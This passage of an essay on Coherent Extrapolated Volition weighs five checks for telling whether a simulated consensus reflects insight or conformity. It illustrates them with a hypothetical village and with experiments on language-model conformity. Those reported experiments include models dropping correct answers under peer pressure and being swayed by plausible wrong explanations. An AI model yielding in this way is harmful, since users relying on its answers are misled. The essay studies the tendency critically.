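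An agreement can also pass this check without coming from insight. If the mill owners had shaped everyone's opinions before the extrapolation began, those opinions would appear in both runs. So would a prejudice that nearly everyone shares.

An experiment with language models shows why people thinking alone need as much time as people thinking together. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, separately answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers with reasons.

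The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. A researcher who compared only the first answers with those given after seeing the group's would have attributed many of these changes to the group. When the copies could see what the others had chosen, they switched to another copy's answer in 29.3% of the cases where their own had survived reconsideration. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. So even after excluding the changes that would have happened anyway, the rest are a mixture of learning and error, and the switching rate alone doesn't show the proportions.

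If the AI discarded everything in the gap to be safe, it would lose the learning too. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 models that several other models all disagreed with them. When the others were wrong, the models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad test of knowledge. Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways of making models hold firm. Five required an immediate answer, and whenever one of these five clearly helped models keep correct answers, it also made them reject more corrections. The strongest method from earlier work raised the share of correct answers kept by 7.9 percentage points and lowered the share of mistakes corrected by 15.3 percentage points.

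### Changing who speaks first and whom people trust

Yudkowsky's survey of possible initial dynamics would vary the procedure. A narrower version would keep the procedure the same and vary the conversations, much as Music Lab let eight separate worlds develop. An AI could rerun the villages' thirty years a thousand times, changing who speaks first and whom their neighbours trust. Unlike the calculation of spread, these reruns could include unrealistic conditions, such as a village where the mill owners always speak last and nobody needs their mill.

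If "keep" wins in nearly every run, the agreement doesn't depend on who spoke first. If "keep" wins in about 71% of the runs and "take" wins in the rest, as in the earlier cascade model, the villagers may be copying the first few speakers.

Changing whom people trust can reveal that repeated averaging has erased their differences. Suppose villages A, B and C disagree about whether widows should keep their land, and only A, which the others trust most, starts in favour. With the weights in the earlier example, all three settle at 0.67 on a scale where 1 means certainly "keep". If A and B swap places in the pattern of trust, all three settle at 0.17, although nobody's starting opinion has changed.

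Whether people reach an insight can also depend on who speaks and when. If Marta speaks only after everyone has taken a side, or if nobody listens to widows, her argument may change few minds. "Keep" might then win in only 40% of the runs, even if it wins for a good reason each time. The AI could partly correct for this by checking how people switch sides after they hear the argument. If they often move from "take" to "keep" and hardly ever move back, the runs probably differ because Marta gets a hearing in only some of them.

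A bias that everyone shares would remain in every rerun. If all hundred villagers begin by assuming that women can't manage land, changing who speaks first would make no difference.

It is also unclear which runs to include. *On the limits of idealized values* gives an example in which you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency, and you end up in Delaware reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. Any life could be rerun with different friends and books, and there is no natural list of alternatives, so a result such as "nine runs in ten" partly reflects the AI's choice of runs. Carlsmith still expects some patterns to hold across different idealized versions of a person. For example, he expects few of them to devote themselves to making as much helium as possible. Reruns may therefore be better at showing that an agreement was accidental than at showing that it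 is sound.

Varying only the speaking order could also give false reassurance. On one of their tests, Hao and colleagues found that the order of the other copies' answers had little effect, but the wording of the instructions, the number of copies and the amount of randomness in the model's output all changed the results.

### Giving the opposite view the same backing

To apply Carlsmith's criterion, that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked for any message, the AI could rerun the extrapolation with the mill owners in favour of "take" and everything else as similar as possible. Both sides would keep their arguments, and only their standing and early support would change hands. The AI could then calculate

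effect of backing = share for "keep" when "keep" has the backing − share for "keep" when "take" has it

In the mill owners' village, 95 people say "keep" in the first run and perhaps 10 in the second, so the effect of backing is 85 points. In Marta's village, the AI gives her opponents the standing and support her side had. They repeat that land belongs with the husband's family, but Marta can still make her argument and they can't answer it. If 85 people still say "keep", the effect is only 10 points.

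Experiments with a similar structure have had mixed results. Franzen and Mader's participants gave quite different political opinions when shown opposite majorities, but the false leads in van de Rijt's experiments wore off. These were short experiments on very different kinds of question, so we can't use them to predict which pattern an extrapolation would follow.

A small effect of backing does not always indicate insight. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models readily conformed to an answer close to their own but hardly at all to a distant one. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five. According to the paper, a few agents could plausibly lead a model to a distant answer in small steps. The villagers might likewise reject "take" only because it has become strange to them. To test this, the AI could have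 the mill owners propose first that widows share the land, then that they rent it out, and finally that they give it up. If the villagers accepted each step, unfamiliarity would explain their earlier resistance better than insight would.

The AI may also be unable to change the message without also changing its backing. People may respect the mill owners partly because they have treated widows fairly, and a family that wanted widows' land might never have gained the same respect. The calculation would then attribute to social standing an effect that came partly from good judgement.

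### Separating people after they agree

Once the villagers agree, the AI could model each of them moving far from the mill, to a place where nobody cares what they think about widows, and ask them again after ten years. If support fell from 95 to 65, their neighbours' agreement had probably been sustaining the view. If it stayed near 95, people would seem to hold the view independently of their neighbours.

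CEV is already meant to ignore views that people only pretend to hold, so separation adds something only when people hold a view sincerely but need others around them to keep holding it. Separation can't detect conformity that people have fully internalized. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room to judge how far a point of light moved. The light was still, but people in groups came to give similar answers, and most kept to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone. The children of the mill owners' village would probably keep to their group's views in the same way.

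Separation can also make good changes look bad. Someone who is generous because their friends expect it may become selfish after ten years alone. If the AI moves people into new communities to avoid this, they may conform to their new neighbours.

Keshmirian and colleagues used a similar sequence with language models in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break moral rules for the greater good. Each model answered alone in one condition, while in the other, two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to reach a consensus, and then each gave a private rating.

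The groups were more accepting than the models that answered alone. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.4 times as high in groups (a log-odds effect of 0.31). For dilemmas about harming somebody directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, the odds were about 1.8 times as high (0.594). Acceptance did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. All six models became more accepting of direct harm, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

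Keshmirian and colleagues think the models changed for a different reason than human groups, which become more sensitive to consequences. Some models became readier to break moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. The researchers also examined how emotional and abstract the models' arguments were and how much they focused on harm, but none of this explained the change.

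Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so they can't have learned from one another's different experiences. But the groups also had many more turns to think, and GPT-4o changed over a third of its contested answers when it reconsidered them alone. The study had no condition in which one model thought for just as long, so it can't show how much of the change came from being in a group.

The paper doesn't compare the private ratings with those at the end of the discussion, as Keshmirian's 2022 experiments with people did, so it leaves open whether the change lasted. It includes one complete discussion, about a parent who must choose which of two children a doctor will kill in an experiment, or lose both. The two copies began with ratings of 2 and 3 for making the choice and ended the discussion at 6. In private they gave 7 and 6. They still supported making the choice once separated,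 although most of the later turns had repeated earlier points and treated the other copy's higher rating as a sign of deeper understanding. One example proves little about language models in general, but it shows how copies could pass this check after giving hardly any new reasons for their agreement.

### Exchanging arguments without names or numbers

In the fifth check, villagers send their arguments to the AI, which removes the names, states each argument once in plain words, and gives everyone the full list. People can then change their minds and reply, but they never learn who holds a view or how many do. In Marta's village, about 92 people might still come to say "keep", because her argument is just as good without her name on it. In the mill owners' village, the number would stay near 60. The main error in comparing people alone and together is that it penalizes them for learning a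 good argument from somebody else, and this check corrects that.

Hiding the numbers could make a large difference. In another test, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o the answers of four supposed peers. The model's final answer was right 14.0% of the time when one of the four was correct, compared with 89.2% when three were. The model saw the right answer in both cases, so the difference came from how many peers gave it.

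But removing the influence of numbers doesn't ensure that good arguments will prevail. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer after seeing the others' bare answers and changed it only after reading their reasons. The change corrected a mistake in 146 of these cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 166, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 175. In cases the researchers selected because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, one peer's wrong answer persuaded it 64.4% of the time without an explanation and 87.0% of the time with a plausible one. Two other models were harder to mislead, but a plausible explanation raised their rates too, from 20.0% to 37.2% and from 23.4% to 54.4%.

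Hussain and Nielbo found that having models reason step by step before answering was a partial remedy. On subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves, this increased the share of correct answers kept by 7.2 points and the share of mistakes corrected by 9.6. It was the only one of the six methods that improved both. On difficult science questions and factual recall, where the models' own reasoning was less reliable, it involved the same trade-off as the other methods. Extrapolated villagers could use step-by-step reasoning to check a claim about widows' harvests. It is less clear what they could check if they disagreed about whether need or family matters more.

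Removing names also removes evidence. A widow's account of going hungry carries more weight when people know that she lived through it. If the claim that widows farm badly comes from a man who wants their land, people ought to know that too. Readers may also guess which view is popular from the length of its list, because a majority will usually think of more arguments for its own side. Some moral growth doesn't come from arguments, and people who become kinder by living with others might not change after reading a list.

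### The checks compared

| Check | Social pressure | Herding | Loss of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone and together | Detects it, unless people had already conformed before the extrapolation | Detects it if the herd chose something most people would reject alone | Detects it if communities would still differ when extrapolated separately |
| Different speakers and patterns of trust | Detects it only if some runs also remove people's power over others | Detects it well | Detects it if the runs change whom people trust |
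| Opposite view with the same backing | Detects it well, if the opposite view isn't too strange to people | Detects it if the opposite view gets the early lead | Detects it if the most trusted community starts with the opposite view |
| Separation | Misses it once people have internalized the view | Usually misses it, because people sincerely think the herd is right | Usually misses it, because people sincerely hold the shared view |
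| Arguments without names or numbers | Removes most of it | Stops people copying opinions, but not bad arguments | Stops people averaging opinions, but not one-sided argument |

An AI could begin by comparing the views people reach alone with those they reach together, and use the other checks when it finds a large gap. Marta's village would fail this first comparison but do well when people exchange arguments anonymously and when her opponents get the same backing. The mill owners' village would do badly on both of those checks.

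An agreement that began in fear could still pass all five checks if the mill owners came to power generations before the extrapolation began. Everyone would already believe in "keep", so the AI would find 95 supporters whether it extrapolated people alone or together, and changing the speakers would make no difference. "Take" might seem too strange for anyone to adopt, even if the mill owners supported it. People would hold the same view after moving away, and they would have plenty of arguments for it.

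### When one model produces all the simulated people

Every check relies on the AI's predictions of how people would behave. Researchers already simulate societies with groups of language-model agents, and some of the errors in these simulations show what could go wrong.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) created groups of 20 agents, gave 16 of them a private objection to a rule or custom, such as a ban on petrol leaf blowers, and told those 16 to try to fit in. In public, they supported the rule or stayed neutral 64% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. When YS removed both the instruction to fit in and the description of what others seemed to think, the rates were still 52% to 92%.

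An agent then spoke out against the rule and asked whether anyone agreed. With seven of the eight models, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of the scenarios. YS also tested four models with a stronger message, which reported an anonymous poll in which 80% of the group opposed the rule. One model never produced such a rise with any message, and two others responded less to the poll than to a vague remark that several people had concerns.

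People often behave differently from these agents. According to YS, telling people what others privately think has quickly changed behaviour in studies of human groups, and societies sometimes abandon a norm suddenly once private dissent becomes public. YS warns that simulations using such agents may overestimate the stability of social norms. An AI that used them to predict the mill owners' village might therefore expect people to stay silent for much longer than they really would. The choice of model also changed the rate of conformity by up to 30 points, and this effect was unrelated to the models' capability. A simulated consensus may therefore reflect the choice of model as much as the views of the people it is meant to represent.

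Simulated people can also agree without influencing one another, because the same model produced them. Hao and colleagues' five copies of GPT-4o gave unanimous answers to 79% of the questions before they had any contact. Judging by the reported accuracy figures, roughly one in seven of these unanimous answers was wrong. One copy was right 75.1% of the time, and a vote among all five was right 76.2%. Five independent respondents, each with a 75% chance of being right on every question, would have produced a correct majority about 90% of the time. The effective number of judgements was therefore much smaller than five.

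The same could happen in CEV. Suppose the AI's model of human psychology slightly exaggerates how much people dislike unequal treatment. Every simulated villager would then find Marta's argument a little too persuasive, whether they considered it alone or in a group, and no matter who spoke first. To check for this, the AI could simulate the villagers using several separately developed models and see whether the villagers still agreed, though models that learned from the same data might share the same mistakes. It could also predict the results of real discussions and compare its predictions with what people then did, which would be possible for a discussion lasting a week but not thirty years.

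None of these experiments extrapolates anyone's volition. The agents have no lives in which to grow up, and their opinions come from training or from a researcher's instructions. They exchange a few messages, mostly about questions with known answers. A superintelligent AI would presumably model people far more accurately, including the differences between them. The experiments still help test the designs of the checks, and they suggest that it is difficult to distinguish learning from copying even when the researchers know the right answers.

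### Asking people which values are wiser

Instead of simulating people, one could ask real people to compare values directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a method for this called Moral Graph Elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about what they think matters in a particular situation, such as advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It records each value as something to look for when choosing, such as whether the advice helps her find people with more experience of life. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in that situation. Their judgments form a network, the moral graph, which links each value to those that people consider wiser.

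The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had decided in advance who counted as an expert.

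This has an advantage over counting supporters. Only a few villagers are widows, but their values could rise to the top of the graph if their neighbours recognized that widows understood the question better. An AI could ask extrapolated people to make the same comparisons.

But Klingefjord and colleagues consulted people as they are now, with their present knowledge and after whatever pressure they have lived under. The participants' satisfaction shows that they accepted the process, but not that the values it favoured were wiser. If the villagers had grown up thinking of the mill owners as the wisest people they knew, the process would probably favour the mill owners' values too.
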